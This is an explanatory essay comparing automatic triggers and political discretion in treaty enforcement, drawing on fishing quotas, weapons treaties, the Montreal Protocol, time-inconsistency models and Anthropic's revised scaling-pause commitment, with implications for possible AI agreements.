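# Automatic Triggers and Political Discretion in Treaty Enforcement, and What They Mean for AI Agreements

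## What makes a treaty's enforcement automatic or discretionary?

A treaty is a binding agreement between states, which are called its parties. Treaty enforcement is what the parties, or the bodies they set up, do to keep a party in compliance or bring it back into compliance after a breach. Some treaties use automatic triggers, under which a stated event or official finding, such as a catch above a fishing quota, brings a stated consequence with no further decision. Others provide for a discretionary response, in which a body examines the breach and may impose a penalty, soften it or do nothing. Many treaties combine the two. States have used both designs to control weapons, trade, pollution and fishing. The drafters of a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) would face the same choice if, for example, they wanted to cap the computing power a developer may use to train one AI system.

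*Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties* (Dunworth, 2019), a review of the law on weapons of mass destruction, describes enforcement as a range of measures, from legal advice and training for officials at the soft end to public criticism and sanctions at the hard end. The choice between automatic and discretionary enforcement matters most towards the hard end, where a government has something to lose.

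### Who enforces a treaty

Inside a state, police and courts enforce the law whether or not the offender agrees. No body has that general authority over states, as Dunworth points out, so states devise separate enforcement mechanisms for each treaty. Most states still keep most of their agreements most of the time, as Dorn and Scott (2000) note in *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties*, and enforcement deals with the exceptions.

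A treaty is usually enforced by its other parties. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes an injured state's remedies as self-help. The state may withdraw an equivalent benefit or suspend foreign aid, if its response is proportionate. Dunworth gives the example of an air services agreement between France and the United States. The United States concluded that France had broken the agreement and barred French planes from landing, and in 1978 a tribunal held that this response was not wrongful. A party may also leave a treaty that another party has broken. Both remedies suit trade or aviation better than disarmament, since few states would want to answer a forbidden chemical weapon with another one, and Dunworth doubts that the law would let them.

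Parties can also enforce a treaty together through an international body. Röben's *The Enforcement Authority of International Institutions* describes arrangements that range from more to less centralised. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, is near the centralised end because its own organs examine suspected breaches, impose penalties and hear appeals. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is less centralised because its dispute procedure starts only when a member brings a case.

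Weapons treaties usually divide the work between a technical body and a political body. *Compliance and Enforcement* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2019) describes international staff inspecting and reporting, while governments carry the burden of acting on the reports. A technical body consists of experts or officials who measure, inspect or judge facts and do not represent governments, such as the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The members of a political body, such as the IAEA's Board of Governors or the UN Security Council, vote as representatives of their governments.

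A technical body depends on its reputation. Revill and colleagues write that it needs competent and independent staff, scientifically sound methods, enough money, and procedures that the parties agreed on beforehand. They cite the fact-finding missions that the chemical weapons organisation improvised during the Syrian war, which critics could accuse of bias partly because states had negotiated so little about how the missions should work. A technical body can still have wide discretion, for example when inspectors choose which factories to visit, and a political body can have none, as when a council of ambassadors must impose a fixed penalty.

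### The steps of enforcement

Röben divides an enforcement procedure into five stages: clarifying the law, determining whether a breach occurred, deciding on the consequences, applying them and following up. To see how automatic enforcement is, it helps to separate seven steps: the obligation, monitoring, the finding, attribution to a state, the decision to respond, the response and its ending. At each step, the drafters can write a rule or leave room for judgement.

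Whether a treaty's enforcement is automatic or discretionary depends first on how precisely the treaty defines its obligations. Abbott and colleagues contrast two traffic laws. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" defines the offence in advance, while "do not drive recklessly" leaves a court to decide afterwards. The tuna quotas in ICCAT (2024), the current programme of the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas, are like the speed limit: Japan's limit for bigeye tuna in 2025 was 13,865.86 tonnes. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty commits its parties to negotiate on disarmament "in good faith", which nobody can measure. National courts turn vague standards into workable law over time, but few treaties have such courts. Abbott and colleagues note that without them, states mostly interpret vague obligations for themselves.

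Monitoring can run on a schedule or depend on a party's decision to request it. Under the tuna programme, members report the catches of their larger vessels every month, and every week once those catches reach 80% of the bigeye limit. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors make routine visits to chemical plants. The convention also allows challenge inspections, which begin only when one party accuses another, but as of 2019 no party had requested one.

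If the data are sound, a breach of a quota can be found by simple subtraction. Under other treaties, finding a breach can take more judgment. Revill and colleagues recount that several minor or technical breaches came to light in the early years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but nobody labelled them non-compliance. The next step is to attribute the breach to a state. For tuna quotas, the fishing vessel's flag settles this, since the catch counts against the flag state. Attribution was harder after the chemical attack at Ghouta in Syria in August 2013. Online videos gave many observers their first sign of what had happened, but accounts of who was responsible conflicted.

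One clause of the tuna programme puts the last steps, which are the decision, the response and its ending, under a rule. By 15 July 2025, members with purse seiners, which are large net-fishing vessels, had to hand over five years of data on their use of floating devices that attract fish. A member that missed the deadline was "automatically and immediately prohibited" from fishing around such devices until the secretariat received the data. No vote is needed to start or lift the ban. When ending a penalty does require a vote, the body that votes can also prolong the penalty. UN sanctions have often lacked a rule for ending them. Dorn and Scott relay a complaint by the UN Secretary-General that the Security Council had no objective criteria for telling when sanctions had achieved their purpose.

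Because the steps are separate, a treaty can be automatic at one and discretionary at the next, as the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change is. According to the climate policy organisation C2ES, the agreement's compliance committee opens a case when a party refers itself, a party misses a required filing or review, a party's reports show significant and persistent inconsistencies, or a problem turns out to be systemic. A missed filing is a plain fact, and no other state has to complain before the committee opens a case. The committee then talks with the party. The UN climate convention's (UNFCCC's) *Modalities and procedures for the effective operation of the committee* requires it to be facilitative and non-adversarial.

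### Four grades of automaticity

The decision and the response are where treaties differ most. Their designs fall into four grades.

| Grade | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed consequence | A stated event or finding brings a stated result, and nobody votes | Excess bigeye tuna catch comes off a later quota |
| Default with override | The result takes effect unless a body votes to stop it | A Kyoto Protocol penalty stands unless three-fourths of the parties overturn it |
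| Guided discretion | A body may choose from a list of measures | The chemical weapons conference may suspend a party's rights |
| Free discretion | A body may do anything within its powers, or nothing | The Security Council hears a complaint about biological weapons |

A hypothetical treaty allows each party to produce 1,000 tonnes of a certain chemical a year. Inspectors find that one party has produced 1,200 tonnes, and nobody disputes the figure.

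Suppose first that the treaty copies the tuna programme. The whole excess comes off the party's limit within two years, so the limit drops from 1,000 tonnes to 800. If the party produces 1,200 tonnes again the next year, its accumulated excess is 400 tonnes, the cut rises to 125% of that, and the limit drops to 500. The commission has to recommend measures at this second stage, but they "shall include" the 125% cut. A 1996 ICCAT rule for bluefin tuna and swordfish gave the commission more discretion over repeat excesses. It also took 100% of a first excess off the next limit, but after a second one the measures "may include" a 125% cut and, if necessary, import restrictions, so the second cut was optional.

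The new limit of 800 tonnes still depends on the party obeying it. Röben makes the same point about Kyoto penalties, which change a state's treaty obligations without physical force. Automatic triggers therefore work most simply when the penalty is itself a change in legal position, such as a smaller quota or a lost right. An embargo is harder to automate because many governments must each instruct their customs officers.

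Under a default with override, a compliance body would order the cut, and the offender would need enough votes to stop it. Röben explains that a Kyoto penalty stays in force during an appeal, and that the parties review it only for unfair procedure. If the invented treaty has 40 parties and all of them vote, the offender needs 30 votes to overturn the cut. If the default were reversed, so that imposing the cut took 30 votes, 11 votes against would be enough to block it. The WTO's reverse consensus rule also works by default, since a measure passes unless every member agrees to reject it. So does the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran, under which suspended sanctions return unless the Security Council votes to keep them suspended.

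With guided discretion, the 1,200 tonnes would lead to a debate. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can ask an offender to put matters right by a deadline, suspend its rights and privileges, recommend collective measures including sanctions, or refer the case to the UN. Dorn and Scott suggest that the rights at stake could include voting in the organisation and trading freely in chemicals. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer also has a list of measures. With such a list, a government knows roughly what it risks and delegates have specific options to debate, though they may still fail to agree on any of them.

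When enforcement is fully discretionary, the 20% has no set meaning. The Biological Weapons Convention lets a party take a complaint to the Security Council, which may order sanctions, issue a statement or leave the complaint unanswered. Dorn and Scott find that very few treaties in any field name specific penalties, which they attribute largely to major powers' preference for judging case by case. There is a reasonable case for that preference, because an excess of 200 tonnes might come from a faulty meter or from the start of a weapons programme, and a fixed rule treats both alike. Abbott and colleagues describe the general trade-off: judging after the event can take account of circumstances, but it makes the rules less clear beforehand.

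### Shielding and even enforcement

Judgement after the event also allows shielding, which is the use of a vote, a veto or influence to spare an ally from a finding or a consequence. The five permanent members of the Security Council can each veto its decisions, and Dorn and Scott call the Council "virtually useless" against any of them or any state under their protection. Revill and colleagues reported the same obstacle two decades later.

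States can shield an ally from penalties without a formal veto. In the mid-1980s, the UN Secretary-General verified that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, in breach of the 1925 Geneva Protocol. Iraq faced criticism but no penalties. Major powers were arming it, and Western governments saw it as an ally against Iran. After the Gulf War of 1990–91, the same government was banned from exporting oil until it gave up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in between, so the comparison is imperfect, but verified use of a banned weapon had clearly not been enough to bring a penalty. An automatic penalty would have removed the vote on whether to penalize Iraq, but it would also have given Iraq's supporters a stronger reason to contest the finding that it had used chemical weapons.

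Dorn and Scott want responses to violations to be impartial, proportionate and automatic, and they treat these as separate principles. An automatic rule can still favor some parties. Enforcement is even-handed when all parties face the same trigger, a similar chance of detection and comparable consequences. A treaty can meet any one of these conditions while failing the others.

The tuna programme has a different rule for a category of small harvesters, which may be sensible. They do not have to repay their excess catch, but if one of them takes more than 1,575 tonnes of bigeye in two consecutive years, a panel of the commission sets it a binding limit.

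To detect breaches, Dorn and Scott recommend equal baseline inspections in every state, with deeper investigation wherever credible evidence of a breach appears. Equal inspections can still miss more in a state that hides its programme than in states that declare everything. Before the Gulf War, IAEA inspectors did not search undeclared sites, and Iraq was able to store some 400 tonnes of undeclared uranium. Satellites and other national intelligence tools can fill such gaps, but only some governments can afford them, and those governments may choose not to share what they see.

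The burden of a penalty is the hardest thing to equalise. A deduction of 200 tonnes would take about 1.5% of the European Union's bigeye limit and about 10% of Belize's. Even if each had exceeded its limit by the same percentage and lost the same share, the deduction would do more harm to a country that depends on fishing.

Evenness is also separate from effectiveness, meaning whether enforcement changes what states do. The Paris committee, for example, opened 208 cases in 2025, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee*, after most parties missed the deadline for new climate plans and many failed to file their first progress reports. C2ES counted 171 parties that were late with their plans, and in 2026 it still counted 45 without one. The trigger applied to rich and poor countries alike, and none faced a penalty. C2ES credits the committee with helping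 to bring in many of the late plans, although some governments would presumably have filed without its letters.

Foster and Voigt (2024), in *Generating Compliance with Multilateral Treaties*, defend this gentler approach. They argue that such committees are quicker and cheaper than courts, and can help a state fix the problem instead of assigning blame for it. They also observe that the committees in environmental treaties have been becoming less tough. Whether that matters depends on why states break their promises. A government that lacks staff or money can use the help. But Dunworth notes that the theory of states as self-interested actors implies that strong sanctions are essential for a government that breaks a treaty because it benefits from doing so.

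## Why would states bind their own future responses?

A penalty can deter a government that would gain from a breach only if the government expects to suffer it. The states that enforce a treaty therefore want others to believe, before any breach, that they will punish one. Once a breach has happened, it is too late to deter it, and punishing it may mean losing trade, an ally's friendship or peace. The threat that was best to make in advance is no longer best to carry out, a problem economists call time inconsistency. This problem is the main theoretical argument for automatic triggers.

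### Time inconsistency

The idea comes from economic policy. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) asks what happens when a government always picks the best policy for its current situation. One example is a flood plain where it would be best for nobody to build. If people knew the government would never build dams and levees there, they would live elsewhere. But once houses stand on the plain, protecting them is the best choice. People expect this, so they build the houses, and army engineers then build the levees. Patents are similar. Once an inventor has developed a product, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but if inventors expected that policy, they would have little reason to start.

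Kydland and Prescott stress that the officials in these examples may weigh the whole future correctly and still end up with a poor result. People act on what they expect the government to do, and they have already acted by the time an official decides. The official then has no reason to consider how expectations of that decision influenced their choices. A rule fixed in advance, such as a law against building on the flood plain, takes that influence into account.

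Barro and Gordon (1983) applied the argument to inflation in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*. In their model, the government's loss in each period is (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ), where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and a and b are positive numbers. The first term is the harm from inflation, and the second is the benefit, such as lower unemployment, from inflation above what people expected.

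When a = 2 and b = 4, a government does best by creating 2% inflation if people expect none. Its cost is then −4, which is a gain. But people can work this out, so they come to expect 2%. The inflation no longer surprises them, and the government's cost rises to 4. A government bound to zero inflation has a cost of 0, which is worse than fooling people but better than the result when everyone knows the government is free to choose.

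### A worked example for treaties

In a treaty, the potential violator takes the place of the house builder. Suppose the other parties, the enforcers, gain 10 if it complies and lose 3 if they punish a breach. The violator gains 5 from a breach but loses 8 if the enforcers punish it.

| Outcome | Enforcers | Violator |
|---|---|---|
| The violator complies | 10 | 0 |
| It breaches and nobody punishes it | 0 | 5 |
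| It breaches and the enforcers punish it | −3 | −3 |

If the response is discretionary, the enforcers decide after the breach, when they can no longer get the payoff of 10. Punishing would give them −3 and doing nothing would give them 0, so they do nothing. The violator foresees this and breaches for a gain of 5, even if the enforcers threatened to punish it.

Under an automatic trigger that the enforcers cannot stop, a state that breached would end up with 5 − 8 = −3, so it complies. The enforcers get 10 and don't lose the 3 that punishment would take from them, because there is no breach to punish.

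Punishment can deter without being certain. A violator that gains 5 from cheating and loses 8 if punished is deterred once the chance of punishment exceeds 62.5%. But that chance depends on detection as well as on the response. If inspectors caught only half of all breaches, this violator would still gain on average from cheating, even if the penalty were automatic.

### Who pays for the punishment

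The example treats the enforcers as a single actor, but when there are several, they also face a free-rider problem. Suppose ten states would each gain 1 from compliance next year, and punishing a breach today would secure that compliance. Together they would give up 3 to gain 10, but a state that punished alone would give up 3 to gain 1. Each state therefore prefers to leave the punishment to others, and the breach may go unpunished.

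*International Treaty Enforcement as a Public Good* (Yang 2006) describes enforcement as a public good because a treaty that violators have learned to respect benefits all its parties, including those that did not help enforce it. Yang finds that the vast majority of treaty violations go unanswered. International law permits several penalties that can hurt, but states seldom use them, so in his view a lack of penalties does not explain the inaction. The treaty on trade in endangered species had seen significant breaches in some 30 years, yet no party had taken a dispute through its formal adjudication procedure. In practice, only powerful states can carry out serious reprisals, because the target may retaliate.

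Unanswered breaches are imperfect evidence of free riding, because some are surely minor or accidental. Yang also cites two prominent scholars of compliance, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who thought that writing deterrent sanctions into treaties was "largely a waste of time". Yang disagrees, but accepts that such sanctions are hard to use well.

A rule can help by dividing the cost of enforcement beforehand. If the ten states had to split it equally, each would pay 0.3 to gain 1. A government could still neglect its share, for instance by enforcing an embargo loosely. Penalties that cost the other parties almost nothing, such as the tuna commission's deductions from a later quota, largely avoid this problem.

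### When the breach is an accident

So far the enforcers lose nothing from the penalty, because the threat always works and they never have to impose it. But threats do not prevent accidents. Suppose a party that means to comply still breaches with probability p, perhaps because a regulator misses something, and that the enforcers now lose 30 if they punish a breach, because doing so would set off a trade war.

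Under the rule, the enforcers get 10 when there is no accident and lose 30 when there is one. If the chance of an accident is p, they get 10(1 − p) − 30p on average, or 10 − 40p. Under discretion they still get 0, because the violator expects no punishment and breaches on purpose. Binding themselves therefore leaves them better off only when p is below 25%. For example, they average 6 under the rule when p is 10% and −6 when p is 40%.

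The limit depends heavily on how much punishing hurts the state that does it. If that loss were still 3, the rule would be worth 10 − 13p and would beat discretion up to an accident rate of about 77%. The limit also depends on how often states would breach without a rule. The example assumes that discretion always leads to breach, but most states usually comply. If the party would comply half the time anyway, discretion would be worth 5, and the rule would beat it only when p was below 12.5%. The case for binding is therefore strongest where the temptation to cheat is large, accidents are rare and imposing the penalty does little harm to the punisher.

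### Overrides

A rule could make an exception for cases in which punishing would be disastrous. But if enforcers can use the exception without penalty, they will use it after every breach, and the rule will no longer bind them. Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, analysed a solution to this problem in central banking. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. This keeps inflation low, but the banker responds too little when the economy suffers a shock. The government therefore keeps the option of dismissing the banker, at some harm to itself. That harm deters dismissal in ordinary times, but when a shock is extreme, the threat of dismissal makes the banker give way.

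The same device would work in the treaty example. Suppose that punishing costs 3 after a deliberate breach and 30 after an accident, and that the enforcers can cancel a penalty by paying 10, for example as compensation to the states the breach harmed. They will punish deliberate breaches, since 3 is less than 10, and cancel the penalty after accidents. Their average result is 10(1 − p) − 10p, or 10 − 20p.

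| Chance of an accident | Strict rule | Rule with an override costing 10 | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| 25% | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 40% | −6 | 2 | 0 |

The override doubles the accident rate the rule can tolerate, from 25% to 50%. But the cost of punishing also depends on the violator. If punishing a small state always costs 3 and punishing a major trading partner always costs 30, the same override would expose the small state to every penalty and excuse the large one every time, even for deliberate breaches. A state could also wait to breach until a crisis made punishing it too costly for its partners. A treaty with an escape clause, which lets a party suspend its own obligations, has to set a price for doing so in much the same way.

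### Repeal and reputation

In 1995 the economist Bennett McCallum raised a more basic objection to schemes for binding central banks. If a government can repeal a rule or decline to enforce it, the temptation to break its promise only becomes a temptation to break the rule. The objection is stronger for states, which write their own treaties and have no government above them. EU governments faced this temptation in 2003, when their deficit rules called for action against France and Germany.

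Moving the problem can still help if repealing the rule is harder than carrying out the punishment. Suppose that the parties can change a penalty only by unanimous vote and after two years' notice. Few governments would seek a change to save 3, but many might to save 30. This works like the costly override, except that nobody deliberately chose how hard repeal would be. A binding rule is therefore likely to hold for modest penalties and fail for those that would hurt the enforcers badly.

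States might also manage without a rule. If they deal with each other year after year, they may punish a breach today so that others believe them later. Barro and Gordon examined this idea in their inflation model by comparing the temptation to cheat now with the later loss from cheating, which they call enforcement. In the example above, a government bound to zero inflation can gain 4 by cheating, but people then distrust it for one period, in which it loses 4. A government that values the next period at half of the present one counts this loss as only 2, so it cheats. It could keep a looser promise of about 0.67% inflation, at which the temptation and the discounted loss are both about 1.8. Reputation achieves part of what a binding rule would, and it achieves less when the government cares little about the future.

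For the treaty enforcers, giving up 3 to secure another round of compliance worth 10 makes sense if they value a benefit in the next round at more than 30% of the same benefit today. Giving up 30 does not, unless the punishment secures compliance for more than three further rounds. Free riding also weakens reputation, because a group's credibility benefits even the members that never contribute to it. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, adds that reputation breaks down less often when conduct is easy to observe. Other states can easily see whether a government raised a tariff it had threatened, but they will find it harder to judge how diligently it policed an export ban.

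### Anthropic's promise to pause

The AI company Anthropic bound itself in a comparable way in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy named levels of AI capability, such as the ability to help someone make biological weapons, and the safeguards that each level required. The company promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. A company's voluntary policy is weaker than a treaty, but the episode shows that a promise can be dropped when its maker is free to amend it.

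The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It gives competition as the reason. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

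In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for the higher levels. The capability levels had also turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Longer laboratory trials ended only after stronger models were available.

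Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave his personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He recalls "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the next set of capabilities, because finding otherwise could have required the company to pause on its own. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls, but his account suggests that a severe automatic consequence can distort the finding that triggers it. A treaty would be exposed to the same pressure.

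Some critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that some observers now considered AI companies' safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were more forgiving. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, but they doubt the company would ever have paused, and they prefer candour to a promise it would not keep.

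The theory fits much of this. The old policy changed the company's behaviour where the burden was bearable. Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025 and has kept them. It gave up the part that might have required a pause, which Karnofsky thought could last for years. He attributes the revision mainly to design flaws, and says he would have pushed for a much less ambitious policy in 2023 had he known how hard it would be to revise. Outsiders cannot easily tell a badly designed promise from one that became inconvenient. McCallum's objection applies in either case, because Anthropic both made the promise and could rewrite it, and by late May 2026 it had issued three more versions.

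The old policy already made Anthropic's promise conditional on competitors' conduct, which might seem to make a promise sturdier by removing the fear of falling behind. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. The next version extended this to any developer about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic had kept the old promise, it could have invoked the clause and carried on.

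The 2026 policy reverses the condition. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if necessary when it has a clear lead, or when it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have contained the risk of catastrophe. Karnofsky points out that it is hard to know what safeguards competitors have, or even how capable their internal models are. Without a clear lead or such evidence, these clauses require no delay. A conditional promise would therefore probably have lapsed without anyone breaking it. For it to hold, someone other than Anthropic would have had to inspect all the developers and decide whether the condition was met, which a treaty could arrange.

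Anthropic has since shown some restraint without a binding rule. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company was putting off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), so the delay may have done it little harm with investors. A pause of several years would test its restraint much more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still rejects a general pause. But he wants legislation that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching safety measures, and such a law would bind his competitors too.

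Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate a slowdown with China, and to resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race. When it is unclear what the other side will do, his plan keeps development paused, while Anthropic's policy generally lets it continue.

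## How does the Montreal Protocol respond to a reported breach?

When a country's promise depends on what its rivals do, someone else needs to check the rivals. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-damaging chemicals, has had a procedure for this since 1992. Its limits are as exact as tuna quotas, and its 198 parties must report figures every year, so most reported breaches can be found by simple subtraction. But the parties decide how to respond case by case, at their discretion, and usually start by offering help.

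### From annual figures to a decision

Each party must report by 30 September how much of each controlled chemical it produced, imported and exported in the previous year. The Protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes 10 tonnes, imports 5 and exports 3 has consumed 12, even if some of it is still in a warehouse. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's staff, compares the result with the party's limit.

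Late reporting is itself a breach. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025) record that 170 parties met the deadline for their 2024 data and that four had still sent nothing a month later. The parties declared all four (Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland and São Tomé and Príncipe) in non-compliance until their figures arrived.

A case can start in three ways under the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV*. Another party can complain in writing, with supporting information. The Secretariat can ask a party about a possible breach, and must normally inform the Implementation Committee if it gets no answer within three months or cannot resolve the matter. A party can also report itself when it cannot comply despite its best efforts. In practice, governments leave it to the Secretariat to raise possible breaches by others. The cases of excess consumption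 in the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026) all came from reported data or the state's own admission.

The full membership elects ten parties to the Committee for two years, taking regional balance into account. The Committee is a political body because its members are states, but most of their representatives are environment officials who run their country's ozone programme. It seeks an "amicable solution" and can gather information inside a country only at that country's invitation. The Secretariat knew of no case in which the Committee had gathered information this way.

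Under paragraph 11 of the procedure, no party involved in a matter "shall take part in the elaboration and adoption of recommendations on that matter". At the July 2026 meeting, the members from Azerbaijan and Saudi Arabia left while the Committee discussed overdue data from several countries, including their own. The rule covers only the Committee's recommendations, so an accused state can still argue its case when the annual Meeting of the Parties decides.

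The Meeting of the Parties "may" call for steps to bring about compliance, but it doesn't have to. It usually adopts the Implementation Committee's recommendations. In November 2025 it adopted all nine of the Committee's draft decisions, according to the *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that covers UN environmental talks.

In one of those decisions, the parties declared Zambia in breach of its limit on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that warm the climate. Zambia had reported consumption equivalent to 857,857 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and its limit was 699,513 tonnes. It then found that it had counted some refrigerant mixtures twice, once as mixtures and once as their ingredients. The Committee accepted the corrected figures and dropped the case. The mistaken finding did little damage because the parties had only asked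 for an explanation and issued a warning.

### A dispute over one seat

The same 2025 meeting ran past midnight because parties disagreed over who should sit on the Committee. The Eastern European group had not agreed on a candidate, partly because some of its members wanted to exclude five Central Asian states from the group. Czechia nominated itself. Russia objected that only a regional group could nominate, although Kazakhstan had just nominated itself to another Protocol body without opposition. Twenty-four parties backed Czechia, and Kyrgyzstan backed Russia.

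The parties could not agree on how to fill the other seats while leaving this one open. They instead adopted Decision XXXVII/21, which authorised an extraordinary meeting in July 2026 to fill the Committee's remaining seats. Until then it had five members instead of ten.

By July there were two candidates for the seat. The Ozone Secretariat warned that a vote would be the first failure to reach consensus in the Protocol's 40-year history. Uzbekistan then withdrew its candidacy, the regional group settled on Azerbaijan, and the parties elected all five new members by acclamation on 14 July. The session lasted 50 minutes, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026).

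The Committee met four days later at full strength, so the dispute did little harm to its casework. But the parties had been unwilling to outvote Russia, so it was able to delay half the appointments to the body that examines every party's compliance, even though it had only one supporter at the decisive session.

### Help, caution and suspension

When the parties adopted the procedure, they also agreed on an indicative list of possible measures. Item A is assistance, such as money, training, technology or help with collecting data. Item B is a caution. Item C is the suspension of specific rights and privileges under the Protocol, including rights to trade. The list does not tie particular measures to how far a party exceeds its limits.

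Saint Vincent and the Grenadines shows how the milder measures work together. In 2024 it consumed HFCs equivalent to 45,975 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against a limit of 25,280. It first offered to return to compliance by 2035, which the parties rejected as too slow. Tight import restrictions then cut its consumption to 17,599 tonnes in 2025, but left too little coolant to service existing equipment. In July 2026 the Committee approved a draft decision that would accept up to 36,002 tonnes for that year, well above the legal limit, on condition that the country complies from 2027. The country would keep its access to assistance and would be cautioned that the parties might turn to item C if it did not comply.

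The parties used item C for the first time in November 2025, against North Korea. The country had broken its limits on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an older group of coolants that harm the ozone layer, and had promised in a plan of action to return to compliance by 2023. It first missed that plan narrowly in 2021, when, according to the Ozone Secretariat, it consumed 58.03 tonnes against a promised 58.00. These are ozone-depleting-potential (ODP) tonnes, which weight each chemical by the damage it does to the ozone layer. North Korea exceeded its limits again in 2023 and 2024. After cautioning it at three earlier meetings, the parties suspended all HCFC trade between North Korea and the other parties until it complies or they decide otherwise.

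The penalty probably had little effect on North Korea, since no party had reported exporting HCFCs to it after 2021. North Korea told the Secretariat that it could not comply because UN sanctions had cut off the equipment and technical help it was due as a developing country. Two UN agencies that used to work there confirmed that the sanctions had ended their projects. The Secretariat replied that it had no authority over sanctions, and the Committee asked the Secretariat to look into an online workshop. The parties could not provide assistance, the first measure on their list, and eventually imposed the penalty, which was the last.

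### A fixed rule for outsiders

The Protocol treats states outside it differently. Article 4 requires every party to ban trade in controlled chemicals with any state that has not joined. The ban on importing the first group of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals the treaty was written to eliminate, began in 1990, and the export ban followed in 1993. These bans apply without a vote and without a committee considering why the state stayed out. The parties' only discretion is to exempt a non-party that they find to be meeting the Protocol's limits and reporting its data.

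An automatic trigger is easier to write for failure to join a treaty than for a breach of its limits, because ratification is a matter of record, while a reported excess of 20 tonnes may be a bookkeeping error. Each party can also enforce the trade ban at its own border, and when imports stop, its chemical producers lose a competitor rather than a customer. The ban was meant to keep factories from moving to countries that had not accepted the limits and to give those countries a reason to join.

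Every state eventually joined, but the trade rule was not the only reason. In 1990 the parties also agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of complying. When China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, they could expect money from the fund if they joined and a loss of trade if they stayed out.

The ban on trade with non-parties now matters mainly for amendments, since a state that has not accepted an amendment can count as a non-party for the chemicals that amendment covers. The 2016 Kigali Amendment added HFCs, and the ban on trading them with non-parties starts in 2033. By July 2026, 173 parties had ratified the amendment, and the other 25 had a reason to do so before the ban begins. The Secretariat had detected no forbidden trade with non-parties for 2024 or 2025.

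### Russia and its neighbours

The procedure's first serious test came in May 1995, when Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine announced that they would have trouble meeting the deadline of 1 January 1996 for industrialised countries to stop producing and consuming CFCs. Their economies had shrunk after the collapse of communism, and converting factories was expensive. The Committee treated the announcement as a self-report.

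In December 1995 the parties recommended international assistance for Russia, but made payment depend on Russia settling any problems over its data with the Committee. They also restricted its exports of the chemicals to Belarus, Ukraine and other former Soviet republics. Although the parties usually decided by consensus, Russia could not block the decision by objecting. The meeting adopted it and recorded Russia's objection.

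The Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, provided about $60 million for Russia's phase-out. Russia shut down its CFC production in December 2000, nearly five years late. The export restriction resembled a suspension of trading rights, though the parties did not classify it as one under item C. It is hard to say how much the restriction contributed to the shutdown, because Russia received the funding during the same period and the funding was also conditional. A grant can enable a bankrupt factory to convert and give the government a reason to report honest figures.

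### Emissions that nobody reported

Russia admitted its breach, but the procedure has much more trouble when reported figures show compliance and atmospheric measurements contradict them. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, once widely used to make insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012, although reported production had been close to zero since 2006. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40–60% of the global rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They estimated that emissions there had grown by about 7,000 tonnes a year.

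In 2018 and 2019 the parties expressed serious concern, asked their scientific and technical panels for more analysis and encouraged all parties to look for illegal production. Their decisions did not blame China, and the parties never declared it in breach. Any government could have filed a complaint with the *Nature* papers as supporting information, but none did. China inspected foam makers and closed illegal plants. By 2019 global emissions were about 18,000 tonnes a year below their 2014–18 average, and emissions from eastern China had returned to roughly their earlier level.

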